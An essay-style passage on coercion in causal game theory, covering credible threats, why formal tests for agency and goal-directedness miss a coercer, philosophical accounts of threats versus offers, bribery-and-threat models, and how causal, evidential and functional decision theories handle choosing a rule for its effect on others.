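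Selten found a difficulty with this in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), where a chain with shops in twenty towns faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. In the last town the chain has no future to protect, so it won't fight. Everybody can predict this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same goes for the eighteenth, and so on back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but thought that a sensible chain would fight early on anyway. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson gave the chain a reason to do so by having the competitors assign a small probability to its preferring to fight. A chain with ordinary preferences then gains by fighting in the early towns, because this keeps competitors from ruling out that it prefers fighting.

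A can also make the threat credible by handing the decision to somebody else. A might hire a collector, pay them a bonus for harming people who refuse, and fine them for harming people who pay. The collector then prefers to harm B after a refusal and to leave it alone after a payment, so by backward induction B pays. But B has to know the terms of the contract and believe that A won't call the collector off. If harming B lowers A's own utility, A would like to call the collector off after a refusal.

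B may also be able to inspect the rule directly. The firm in the job market example uses an automated hiring system, so a worker who could read the program would know the firm's rule without waiting to see whom it hired. But the firm isn't committed to that rule if it can rewrite the program after workers have made their choices.

### When the target sees the rule imperfectly

B may pay even if it is uncertain about A's rule. If B thinks that A has the threatening rule with probability m, and otherwise never harms anyone, B pays when m is above 0.4, the same threshold as for random harm.

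How much an imperfect inspection helps A depends on what B believed beforehand. Suppose B's inspection is right 90% of the time and 20% of the people in A's position have the threatening rule. If the inspection indicates a threat, the probability that the threat is real is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and B pays. If only 5% have the threatening rule, the probability after the same result is about 0.32, so B refuses even when the threat is real.

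A might also bluff. The framework of Mishra and colleagues covers this case, because it lets someone show one agent a change in the game and then undo it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a designer lets Alice believe that both prisoners will go free if both cooperate, waits until she has chosen her strategy, and withdraws the offer before Bob chooses his. A can bluff in the same way by showing B a threatening decision rule. Once B has decided to pay, A can go back to never harming anyone and still collect its 3.

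Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight errors in observation can destroy a leader's advantage if the follower has firm expectations. Suppose the follower in Mishra and colleagues' example gets a slightly unreliable report of the leader's action. If the follower is certain that the leader has committed to bottom, it will dismiss any report of top as an error and play right. The leader can then play top and get 4 instead of 3, so the follower's certainty is unjustified. If neither agent randomises, the only outcome left is the original equilibrium, which gives the leader 2. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), by Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens, shows that the advantage is not always lost, because there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the agents may randomise and the errors are small.

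The threat in the payment example is more robust than this, because A gains nothing by secretly dropping it. If B is certain that A punishes refusals, B pays regardless of the report, and A gets 3 whether or not it has kept the threat. But if B is certain that A never harms anyone, B treats a report of a threat as an error and refuses. A then has no reason to commit to a threat, so this belief sustains itself too. A could count on getting 3 if reports were reliable, but with unreliable reports it may get 3 or nothing, depending on what B expected. If harming B lowers A's utility and B sometimes refuses by mistake, A gains by secretly dropping the threat, so B can no longer be certain that A has kept it.

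## Why does a formal test for agency overlook the coercer?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a plug, but the rock isn't an agent because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. To tell whether a system is an agent, someone has to change how its actions affect the world and check whether it adapts.

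Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history one includes. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a fully trained reinforcement learning policy is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

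The formal definition of agency misses a blackmailer, A, who threatens people in order to get paid, even though A seems to be an obvious agent. The definition depends on what would happen if A's actions had different effects, but the payment depends on A's decision rule, not on its decision.

### Terminal edges

The test has to separate what an agent wants from what it takes into account. The mouse's rule depends on both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because slipping can keep it from getting the cheese.

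Kenton and colleagues capture this with terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism W̃ to the mechanism Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions. First, Ṽ must still respond to W̃ after the experimenter stops W from affecting any other variable, which shows that W matters for its own sake. Second, Ṽ must stop responding to W̃ after the experimenter stops V from affecting any other variable, which shows that V was responding because of what it could bring about. The experimenter stops a variable from affecting others by changing the mechanisms of the variables it points to so that they ignore all their inputs, and tells the agents about the change.

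The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice is not. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it ate, the mouse would ignore the ice.

Algorithm 1 finds the mechanised graph by testing each ordered pair of variables for an edge while holding all the others fixed. It then checks which edges between mechanisms are terminal. Algorithm 2 turns the result into a game by labelling W a utility and V a decision for every terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, and it labels everything else a chance variable.

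### Running the test on the payment example

The payment example has four mechanisms, Ã, B̃, Ũ_A and Ũ_B, which form twelve ordered pairs. Only two pairs give an arrow. The table shows those two and the three pairs that could have revealed A as an agent.

| Arrow tested | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ã → B̃ | A's rule, from "never harm" to "harm only after refusal" | Both agents' payoffs | B starts paying | Arrow, not terminal |
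| Ũ_B → B̃ | B's loss from paying, from 2 to 6 | A's threat | B stops paying | Terminal edge |
| Ũ_A → Ã | A's payoff from a payment, from 3 to −3 | B's rule | None | No arrow |
| Ũ_B → Ã | B's loss from paying, from 2 to 6 | B's rule | None | No arrow |
| B̃ → Ã | B's rule, from "pay" to "refuse" | Both agents' payoffs | None | No arrow |

The arrow Ũ_B → B̃ is terminal because U_B affects nothing else, and because B would have no reason to respond if its choice didn't affect U_B. The arrow Ã → B̃ isn't terminal. B responds to A's rule only because A can harm it, so B stops responding once A's action has no effect on U_B.

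The row for Ũ_A → Ã determines whether the test identifies A as an agent. With B's rule held at "pay", A's four rules tie at 3 before the change and at −3 after it. A breaks both ties with the same fixed order of preference, so it keeps the same rule.

Algorithm 2 therefore receives a single terminal edge. It correctly labels B a decision and U_B a utility, but it labels A and U_A chance variables. The resulting graph shows one agent facing a hazard, as if B were deciding whether to climb an electric fence. The algorithm assigns the same labels in the original game, where A doesn't observe B's choice.

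Repairing the test requires changing the experiments as well as Algorithm 2. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is accurate and that the mistake comes from Algorithm 2. But Algorithm 1 would produce the same graph if we replaced A with a machine that had one permanent setting and harmed everyone who refused to pay, so changing Algorithm 2 alone could not make the test distinguish A from the machine.

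### The assumption that fails

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the right game under five assumptions, and this game breaks one of them. The assumption concerns a graph that links each decision to every utility of its owner that it can reach along a directed path without passing through another of the owner's utilities. Each connected cluster in that graph must contain the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each. B and U_B form such a cluster. A and U_A are not linked, so they fall into separate clusters, and neither cluster has both a decision and a utility.

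The stated reason for the assumption is to identify which decisions belong to the same agent. If an agent's decisions fell into separate clusters, it could reason about each cluster independently, and no experiment could show whether they belonged to one agent or several. But the proof also needs the assumption to identify decisions at all. It takes a path from a decision D to a utility U and changes the mechanisms along the path so that each variable copies the one before. U then equals 1 if the agent chooses 1, so the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the relationship, the agent chooses 0, and this change in its decision rule produces the terminal edge. The proof can't be applied to A because no path leads from A to U_A.

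The proof uses the same paths to find utilities and to determine which agent each one belongs to. The second step can fail even when the utilities are found correctly. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot assistant share one utility, and Algorithm 2 treats them as one agent.

The experimenter in these proofs can change how a variable depends on its existing causes but can't give it new ones. Mishra and colleagues do allow new arrows, so a simple repair would be to add an arrow A → U_A. Suppose the experimenter charges A a fee for every harm, then replaces the fee with a bonus, and tells A each time. A goes from never harming B to always harming it, so Ũ_A → Ã becomes a terminal edge and Algorithm 2 labels A and U_A correctly. This shows that A cares about U_A, but not whether A uses threats to get paid, because an A that had its threatening rule only through a tie-break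 would respond in the same way.

### A coercer that chooses its rule deliberately

Kenton and colleagues also ask how to extend Algorithm 2 to agents who, unlike the A in the table, exploit the influence of their decision rule. Such an agent might seem easier to detect because it adapts. Suppose A chooses the rule with the highest EU_A(π_A, BR_B(π_A)), its payoff once B has responded. If payments start to cost A 3 instead of earning it 3, and both agents are free to adapt, A drops the threat.

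The test would still miss the coercer. Before changing A's payoffs, the experimenter fixes every other mechanism, including B's rule, and A knows this. A's threat then can't change B's rule, so A's four rules tie again and A doesn't respond to the new payoffs. A coerces B through the path Ã → B̃ → B → U_A, and fixing B's rule cuts the first arrow.

The result is also inconsistent. A graph with no arrows into Ã implies that no change elsewhere can alter A's rule, yet a change in A's payoffs does alter it when B is free to respond. This A responds to whether B chose its rule or the experimenter fixed it, not to what the rule is. The rule may be "pay" in both cases, but A has a reason to threaten only when B chose it. The proof that Algorithm 1 finds the right graph doesn't cover this A, because it assumes that each mechanism depends only on the values of the others.

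### Letting the target respond

The experimenter could leave B's rule free while testing A, or could fix B's rule without telling A, since Mishra and colleagues allow interventions that only some agents can see. (In the second case, A would have to be told its new payoffs directly, because if it learned from experience it would notice that B had stopped reacting.) Either way, A drops its threat when payment would lower its utility, and the arrow Ũ_A → Ã appears. The arrow is terminal, because A stops caring about its payoffs from payment if it cannot affect B.

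Unfortunately, A's rule now responds to B's payoffs too. If B came to enjoy what A does to it, A would have to do it when B pays instead of when B refuses. U_B affects no other variable, so the arrow Ũ_B → Ã also qualifies as terminal. Terminal edges then connect both decisions to both utilities, so Algorithm 2 detects the coercer but merges it with its victim into a single agent that owns both decisions and both utilities.

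The same thing would happen with the actor and the critic. If the critic could adapt, changing its utility would change its predictions and therefore the actor's behaviour, so the algorithm would treat the critic's utility as the actor's. Holding other mechanisms fixed prevents such mistakes, so the test can't simply drop that condition.

A better repair is to replace B with a stand-in that the experimenter programs. Whatever B's payoffs are, the stand-in pays whenever A's rule makes the probability of harm at least 0.5 higher after a refusal than after a payment. Mishra and colleagues' framework permits this because an intervention can replace the way an agent chooses its rule. A can now threaten the stand-in, so A still responds to changes in its own payoffs but no longer to changes in B's. The condition for a terminal edge must also change to require that A stop responding once the stand-in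 ignores A's rule.

This would distinguish A from B, and a deliberate coercer from an A that has its threat by accident. The accidental threatener keeps its threat however its payoffs change, so it remains a chance variable, as the causal definition implies it should. In larger systems, however, the experimenter would have to guess which agents to replace and how the stand-ins should react. With ten other mechanisms, the experimenter would face 1,024 possible sets to replace.

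### Other assumptions about rationality

Hammond and colleagues offer a more general way to describe how agents choose, called a rationality relation. It specifies which decision rules an agent might adopt, given the other mechanisms in the game. Best response is one such relation, and others describe agents who settle for a good enough result. A mechanism is relevant to an agent's rule if changing that mechanism alone can change which rules the relation allows.

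For a deliberate coercer, the relation would allow only the rules that maximise EU_A(π_A, BR_B(π_A)). Both agents' payoffs are then relevant to A's rule, but B's actual rule isn't, because A works out how B will respond. The mechanised graph gains the arrows Ũ_A → Ã and Ũ_B → Ã, but only because the modeller has already assumed that A chooses its rule in this way.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is the closest published step towards a repair. It defines an agent relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, and counts a mechanism as an agent if it always responds as the relation requires. Any variable meets this definition if the utility is constant, so the paper calls an agent non-trivial only if its rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This extra condition is also needed for A when the relation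 is best response. Every rule is a best response for A, so even a coin toss in A's place would count as an agent pursuing U_A, though only a trivial one.

They also define first mover rationality. A first mover has beliefs about which other variables are agents and what those agents want, and it chooses on the assumption that those agents will best respond. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and their shared utility is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. Agents who only best respond can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can't be described as a single agent maximising the shared utility. First movers with accurate beliefs both choose 1, so the pair can be described that way.

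Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss threats, but their definition applies to the payment example. If A believes that B is an agent with utility U_B, the threat is the only one of A's four rules that a first mover would choose. If payments cost A 3, it would choose any of the other three. The definition then counts A as a non-trivial agent pursuing U_A. But someone must first propose A's utility, beliefs and kind of rationality. The definition can be used to confirm that A is a coercer, but Kenton and colleagues wanted a procedure that would discover this from experiments. No such procedure for this game seems to have been published by late 2026.

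### Measuring goal-directedness instead

Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. The first assumes that the system pursues a given utility with some degree of competence and otherwise acts as randomly as possible, and the second assumes that it acts completely at random. The score is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second, in natural logarithms. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

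The score is provably always zero for a utility that the decision can't affect, so this measure also overlooks A. Harming B and not harming B give A the same utility, so the hypothesis that A wants to be paid doesn't help predict which it will do, however consistently it punishes refusals.

If A's blackmail succeeds every time, A gets the maximum score of 0.69 for pursuing B's utility. B always pays, so A never harms B, and an agent devoted to B's welfare would act the same way after a payment.

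One could apply the measure to A's choice of rule, treating B's response as part of the environment. The choice then affects U_A, and an A that always picks the threat from its four rules scores ln 4, or about 1.39, again the maximum. But an A that had the threat by accident would get the same score, because the measure depends only on what A does in one environment. MacDermott and colleagues also count the worst possible policy as fully goal-directed, so the score would stay at 1.39 if payments began to lower U_A by 3 and A kept threatening. They mention a signed version of the measure, which would distinguish this case by turning negative.

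In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more broadly to the assumption that other agents' decisions have no effect on an agent's utility. They imagine a mouse that watches another mouse move away from the cheese. To decide what to do, the first mouse has to know whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. They argue that dropping the assumption brings the problem closer to game theory.

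### Who decides what counts as a rule?

All the causal tests above assume that somebody has already divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. Ryan Carey, a co-author of Hammond and colleagues' work on causal games, raised this in an Alignment Forum comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper. Carey agreed that the definition works once the division is in place. But applying it to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape the policy represent its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

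Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that a natural division follows from the ordinary variables alone if the game is repeated. The reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in his view it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone having to redesign, retrain or re-evolve them.

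Everitt's answer explains where rules can come from, but the modeller must still make choices that affect the test's result. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. The blueprint is the decision when all three variables are in the graph, but the thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves the blueprint out.

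Such a choice can determine whether the test works for a coercer. Suppose A signs a binding contract to harm B after a refusal, and shows it to B before B chooses. The modeller could treat the contract as A's decision rule, as in the payment example, and the test would overlook A. But the modeller could instead draw the signing as an ordinary decision N that B observes, and treat the harm as a chance variable that depends on the contract and B's choice. The graph then contains the path N → B → U_A, so A's utility is a descendant of its decision and the assumption about clusters holds.

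In this version, the unmodified algorithms find both agents and distinguish between them. The experimenter still fixes B's rule, but the rule is now something like "pay if there is a contract", so B's action can change with A's decision while its rule stays the same. B's fixed rule serves the same purpose as the programmed stand-in. The graph can be redrawn this way only if A settles its rule at a definite moment and B sees it do so. If B instead learns over many rounds that A punishes refusals, there is no single act of signing to put in the graph.

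## What makes the influence coercive rather than an offer or a warning?

A contract to harm people who refuse to pay and a shop's promise to refund faulty goods both change what other people do. Both work through the path Ã → B̃ → B → U_A, as does a band's influence on the fan who follows it to town 1. To call A's influence coercive, we also need to know how A would otherwise have treated B, and why A adopted its rule.

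### Threats and offers have the same form

Most philosophers of coercion start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry breaks his account into six conditions. In terms of the payment example, A coerces B if and only if:

- A aims to keep B from refusing;
- A communicates a claim to B;
- the claim is that A will respond to a refusal in a way that makes refusing less attractive to B than paying;
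- B finds the claim credible;
- B pays;
- B pays partly to make the harm less likely.

On Nozick's account, A coerces B only if B complies, and does so because of the threat. If B refuses and A harms it, A has only attempted coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. The robber has not coerced this victim, because the threat was not the reason for complying. Some later writers, such as Grant Lamond, disagree that coercion has to succeed and treat it as a technique that may or may not work.

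It is less clear how communication fits a causal game, because B may learn A's rule from earlier rounds without A announcing it. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* analyses threats as speech acts but allows actions to convey them too, as when a state that has made demands moves troops to the border. B could learn just as much from A's record of punishing refusals.

Nozick still needed a way to tell threats from offers, because in both, one person proposes to do something if and only if the other does something. A robber and a drug company could each propose "your money or your life". Nozick compared the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would have gone for the target without it. A threat, unlike an offer, makes the target worse off than this baseline.

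The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to whichever half of the proposal the target likes less. For a robber's victim, that half is "if you keep your valuables, I will harm you". People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so this is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is "if you don't pay, you get no holiday". People who don't pay normally get no holiday anyway, so this is an offer.

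In a causal game, we can represent the baseline by a default rule for A. The table shows what happens to B when A switches from different defaults to "harm only after refusal", assuming B chooses its best response given what it knows.

| A's default rule | B's utility under the default | B's utility under "harm only after refusal" | What A has made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never harm | 0 | −2 | A threat |
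| Harm half the time, whatever B does | −2.5 | −2 | A mixture |
| Always harm | −5 | −2 | An offer |

Whether A's rule is a threat or an offer depends on what A would do without it. If A would never harm B, the rule leaves B worse off by 2. If A would always harm B, the rule leaves B better off by 3, because B loses 2 instead of 5. In both cases, B pays and A gets 3, so what happens in the game is the same.

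Philosophers call a mixture of a threat and an offer a "throffer". Here, refusing becomes worse for B, at −5 instead of −2.5, while paying becomes better, at −2 instead of −4.5. Judged by what happens after a refusal, this is a threat, although B ends up 0.5 better off. More generally, suppose A by default harms B with probability d whatever B does. B gains overall from the new rule if d is above 0.4, but refusing gets worse for any d below 1. When d is between 0.4 and 1, comparing B's total utility therefore gives a different answer from comparing what happens after a refusal.

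### Expected or owed?

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave. In the payment example, the expected default would be "always harm" and the moral default "never harm".

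When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer should supply no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this proposal is also a threat.

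Michael Gorr argued that if the target's preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But people would prefer to get many things for free, so this view would count too much as coercion. For example, an electricity company would be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity.

The expected baseline also has problems. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer.

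Alan Wertheimer defended the moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, usually because it would violate their rights. This account correctly classifies the cases of the slave and the electricity customer, but it has difficulty with legitimate force. As Kiener notes, "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems coercive even when a police officer has the right to say it. Blackmail is also difficult, because someone who threatens to report a crime is entitled to report it. Some defenders of moral baselines therefore add that a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties a permissible act to an unrelated demand.

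If A gains or loses by harming B, we can infer from its payoffs whether it would harm B by default. In the payment example, A is indifferent, so we have to infer the default from something else, such as A's past behaviour.

If past behaviour sets the baseline, A could harm everybody for a year, whatever they did, and then sell relief from the harm as an offer. David Zimmerman discussed a similar case, in which an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. He argued that the baseline should leave out the employer's interference, so the offer counts as coercive. One could reply that the employer coerces the worker by stopping the boats and merely exploits the result by offering the job. On either description, a default that A created for this purpose shouldn't excuse A.

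### Warnings and promises

Schelling instead distinguished threats from warnings by what the speaker would want to do if the other person didn't comply. Someone making a threat would prefer not to carry it out, whereas someone giving a warning would have reason to act anyway. In Schelling's example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat, because you would prefer not to.

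A warning tells the target about a rule that the speaker already has. In the payment example, the default for a warning is therefore that A already follows "harm only after refusal" and B doesn't know it. If B wrongly believes that A never harms anyone, B refuses and gets −5. If A tells B the truth, B pays and gets −2, so the warning leaves each of them 3 better off.

Schelling also observed that a threat of destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. A promise here commits the speaker to treating the target better than the speaker would otherwise want to. Harming B only after a refusal involves both a threat and a promise, and A's payoffs determine which of them needs a commitment. If A loses by harming B, only the threat needs one. An A that gains by harming B is merely warning B about refusals, but it must commit to sparing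 B after a payment. By the expected baseline, A is then making an offer, since it would otherwise have harmed B whether or not B paid.

If A is exactly indifferent between harming B and leaving B alone, its rule fits neither of Schelling's categories. The rule is not strictly a threat, because A would not prefer to leave B alone, and it is not a warning, because A has no reason to harm B.

Schelling's and Nozick's distinctions can also classify the same act differently. A robber who enjoys shooting people who refuse is only warning them in Schelling's sense, but is still threatening them relative to the moral baseline.

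### Silver or lead

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) uses threats to explain how interest groups influence governments. In its model, policymakers are honest, and groups can harass them but not bribe them. Without such groups, the wish for re-election would lead policymakers to choose good policies in all circumstances, but with the groups present they do so only in some. Voters therefore have reason to make harassment more expensive, make holding office more rewarding, elect "strong" leaders, and even ignore bad press about a politician's private life.

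Di Tella told ProMarket that he knew officials who took no money and still couldn't deliver good regulation. The usual theory, in which groups can only offer bribes, implies that honest officials should be able to deliver it.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, combined bribes with threats. The title, "silver or lead?", is the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges and other officials. In the model, a group wants a favour worth π to it and makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, with a bribe b for accepting and a punishment p for refusing. The official earns a wage w and loses c by doing the favour, for example through guilt or the risk of getting caught. The official accepts if

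w + b − c ≥ w − p, or equivalently b ≥ c − p.

Each unit of punishment the group threatens reduces the bribe it has to offer by one unit. But Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the group always carries out its threat, so it has to spend resources punishing officials who can't accept the bribe, perhaps because somebody is watching them. They also assume that small bribes and small punishments both take very few resources, so an active group uses some of each.

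Suppose that w = 10 and c = 4, that half of officials can accept, and that a bribe b costs the group b²/2 and a punishment p costs it p²/2. A group that could only bribe would offer 4, leaving the official with 10 + 4 − 4 = 10, the same as if the group didn't exist. If the group can also threaten punishment, its best choice is b = 2 and p = 2. An official who accepts then gets 10 + 2 − 4 = 8, and one who refuses gets 10 − 2 = 8. If the default is that the group leaves officials alone, the official who takes the bribe and the one who refuses it are both worse off by 2.

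Threats also make influence worthwhile for more groups. With these numbers, a group that can only bribe needs a favour worth at least 8 to cover its costs, while a group that can also threaten needs one worth only 4.

In an earlier stage of the model, people decide whether to seek office. Private employers pay people according to their ability, and the recruiter picks the most able applicant, so the official's ability matches what the job is worth. In the example, the official's ability drops from 10 to 8. Cheaper threats always lower the quality of officials. Cheaper bribes lead groups that were already active to threaten less, but they could also lower quality by drawing in new groups that use both bribes and threats.

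The paper's real cases suggest that a threat may work with little actual punishment. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

The direction of payment doesn't show whether there was a threat. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005) conclude in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* that lobbying and extortion have the same formal structure. In their model, a group can both pay a target for a favour and threaten to harm it for refusing. When punishment is certain, the target accepts any payment of at least m − r, where m is what the favour costs the target and r is the harm. With m = 3, the group pays the target 2 if r = 1, but the target pays the group 2 if r = 5.

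The model has been applied to a legal dispute in which the baseline is the sentence a defendant deserves. Suppose that a judge took bribes, and that some defendants refused to pay and went to prison. These defendants got the sentences they deserved if the judge was selling leniency, but harsher ones if he was punishing refusals. Ian Ayres argued that they should have new trials, while Judge Richard Posner doubted that their sentences had been too harsh. In the model, the judge gains by giving defendants who don't pay worse sentences than they deserve, because later defendants then pay more. This supports Ayres about the judge's incentives, though it can't show what any particular judge did.

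### Testing a causal definition

We can now try to define coercion in a causal game. Let δ be A's default rule. A coerces B, relative to δ, if A harms B only when B refuses, A adopted this rule in order to change B's choice, and B is worse off than under the default:

EU_B(π_A, BR_B(π_A)) < EU_B(δ, BR_B(δ)).

With "never harm" as the default, the threat in the payment example counts as coercive, since −2 is less than 0. A spiteful A that always harms B isn't coercive, because B can't avoid the harm by paying. The band isn't coercive either, since it harms nobody. If A has the threatening rule only because of how it breaks ties, B loses just as much, but A isn't coercive because it didn't adopt the rule to influence B. This agrees with Nozick, who required coercion to have an aim.

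The requirement that A harm B *only* after a refusal is too strict. Suppose A harms B after 90% of refusals and 30% of payments. B gets −3.5 on average by paying and −4.5 by refusing, so it pays and ends up worse off than under the original threat. The definition should cover this case even though A sometimes harms B after being paid. A better requirement is that refusing raise the probability of harm by enough to change B's best reply.

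A test that compares B's total utility also fails to count some threats as coercive. If A used to harm B half the time and now threatens certain harm unless B pays, B pays and ends up slightly better off than before. B also ends up better off when a kidnapper demands a small service and pays lavishly for it. The Stanford test counts both as coercive because it compares B's utility after a refusal.

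A robber who enjoys shooting people who refuse wrongly counts as not coercive under the condition about A's purpose. This robber would have the same rule even if nobody ever responded to it, but announces it to get wallets. The definition should therefore also cover an A that makes a demand, or reveals its rule, to change B's choice.

These repairs would not settle every disagreement. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" meets the definition if the default is not shooting. That result suits people who think coercion can be justified, but not those who think it is wrong by definition. Joel Feinberg argued that some offers are also coercive, such as a millionaire's offer to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. The definition excludes this case because the millionaire threatens no harm beyond what the illness would do anyway.

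The definition also doesn't depend on how serious the threat is. If we divide all of B's losses by 100, so that B loses 0.02 by paying and 0.05 if harmed, B's best response is still to pay. Wertheimer also required that the target have no reasonable choice but to give in, which excludes trivial threats. Best responses depend only on which option is better, so we can't use them to determine when it would have been reasonable to ask B to refuse.

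## Is it rational to choose a decision rule for its effect on others?

A has no reason to prefer the threat to its other rules if it takes B's rule as given, but the threat gives it 3 more utility than any of them if it takes B's response into account. Whether A should take that response into account is a version of an old dispute in decision theory.

The main decision theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, but disagree about how to calculate it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses three methods using mechanised graphs. Let D be the decision, D̃ the decision rule and obs what the agent has observed. "Do" stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, so that its value is no evidence about its usual causes.

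- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- Evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, since an action can be a sign of something it didn't cause. Functional decision theory recommends the rule with the best effects, calculated without using what the agent has observed.

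Functional decision theory is the newest of the three. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent as choosing the output of a mathematical function, which a copy of the agent or someone's mental model of it might also compute. MacDermott and colleagues divide this idea into two parts. The first, "updatelessness", means choosing a rule instead of an action and not conditioning on observations. The second is a "logical" notion of causation, in which changing the function changes every system that computes it.

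### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first published the standard test case in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule affects its winnings along the path D̃ → P̃ → P → U, where P is the prediction and P̃ is the mechanism that produces it. A's rule affects U_A along the same path, with B in the predictor's place. But in Newcomb's problem the agent's action also affects its utility directly, because taking both boxes adds $1,000.

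Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the action can't change what is in the opaque one. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Functional decision theory gives the same two figures, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule. Taking one box is better on the evidential calculation whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

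In a second version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in one box if it expects the agent to take only that box when the million is visible. Evidential decision theory now recommends taking both boxes, because an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it by acting. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000. Agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while agents who leave the $1,000 when they see the million average $990,010.

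The prediction must be about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If it were about what the agent will actually do, an agent could falsify it by taking both boxes when the million was there and one box when it was missing. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that predictions should depend on an agent's decision rule, not on its decision. In the payment example, B likewise responds to part of A's rule, namely what A would do after a refusal. B's choice can't depend on A's actual action, because A acts after seeing B's choice and each would then depend on the other.

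Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they will do, however they reach the decision. Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors often call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which theory does better depends on the measure. People who leave the $1,000 are richer on average, but anyone who has already seen the million gets more by taking both boxes.

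### The two games

In the matching game, A's band earns 3 whenever the fan B comes to town 1. Suppose that A plays in town 1 with probability s. A considers every value of s equally likely, while B knows s from experience and goes to town 1 if s is above one half.

Tonight's venue has no effect on where B goes, so on the causal calculation both venues are worth 1.5 and A is indifferent. On the evidential calculation, learning that A plays in town 1 raises the probability that s is above one half from 0.5 to 0.75, so town 1 is worth 2.25 and town 0 is worth 0.75. Under functional decision theory, A compares values of s directly. Any s above one half is worth 3 and any s below it is worth 0, so A should usually play in town 1.

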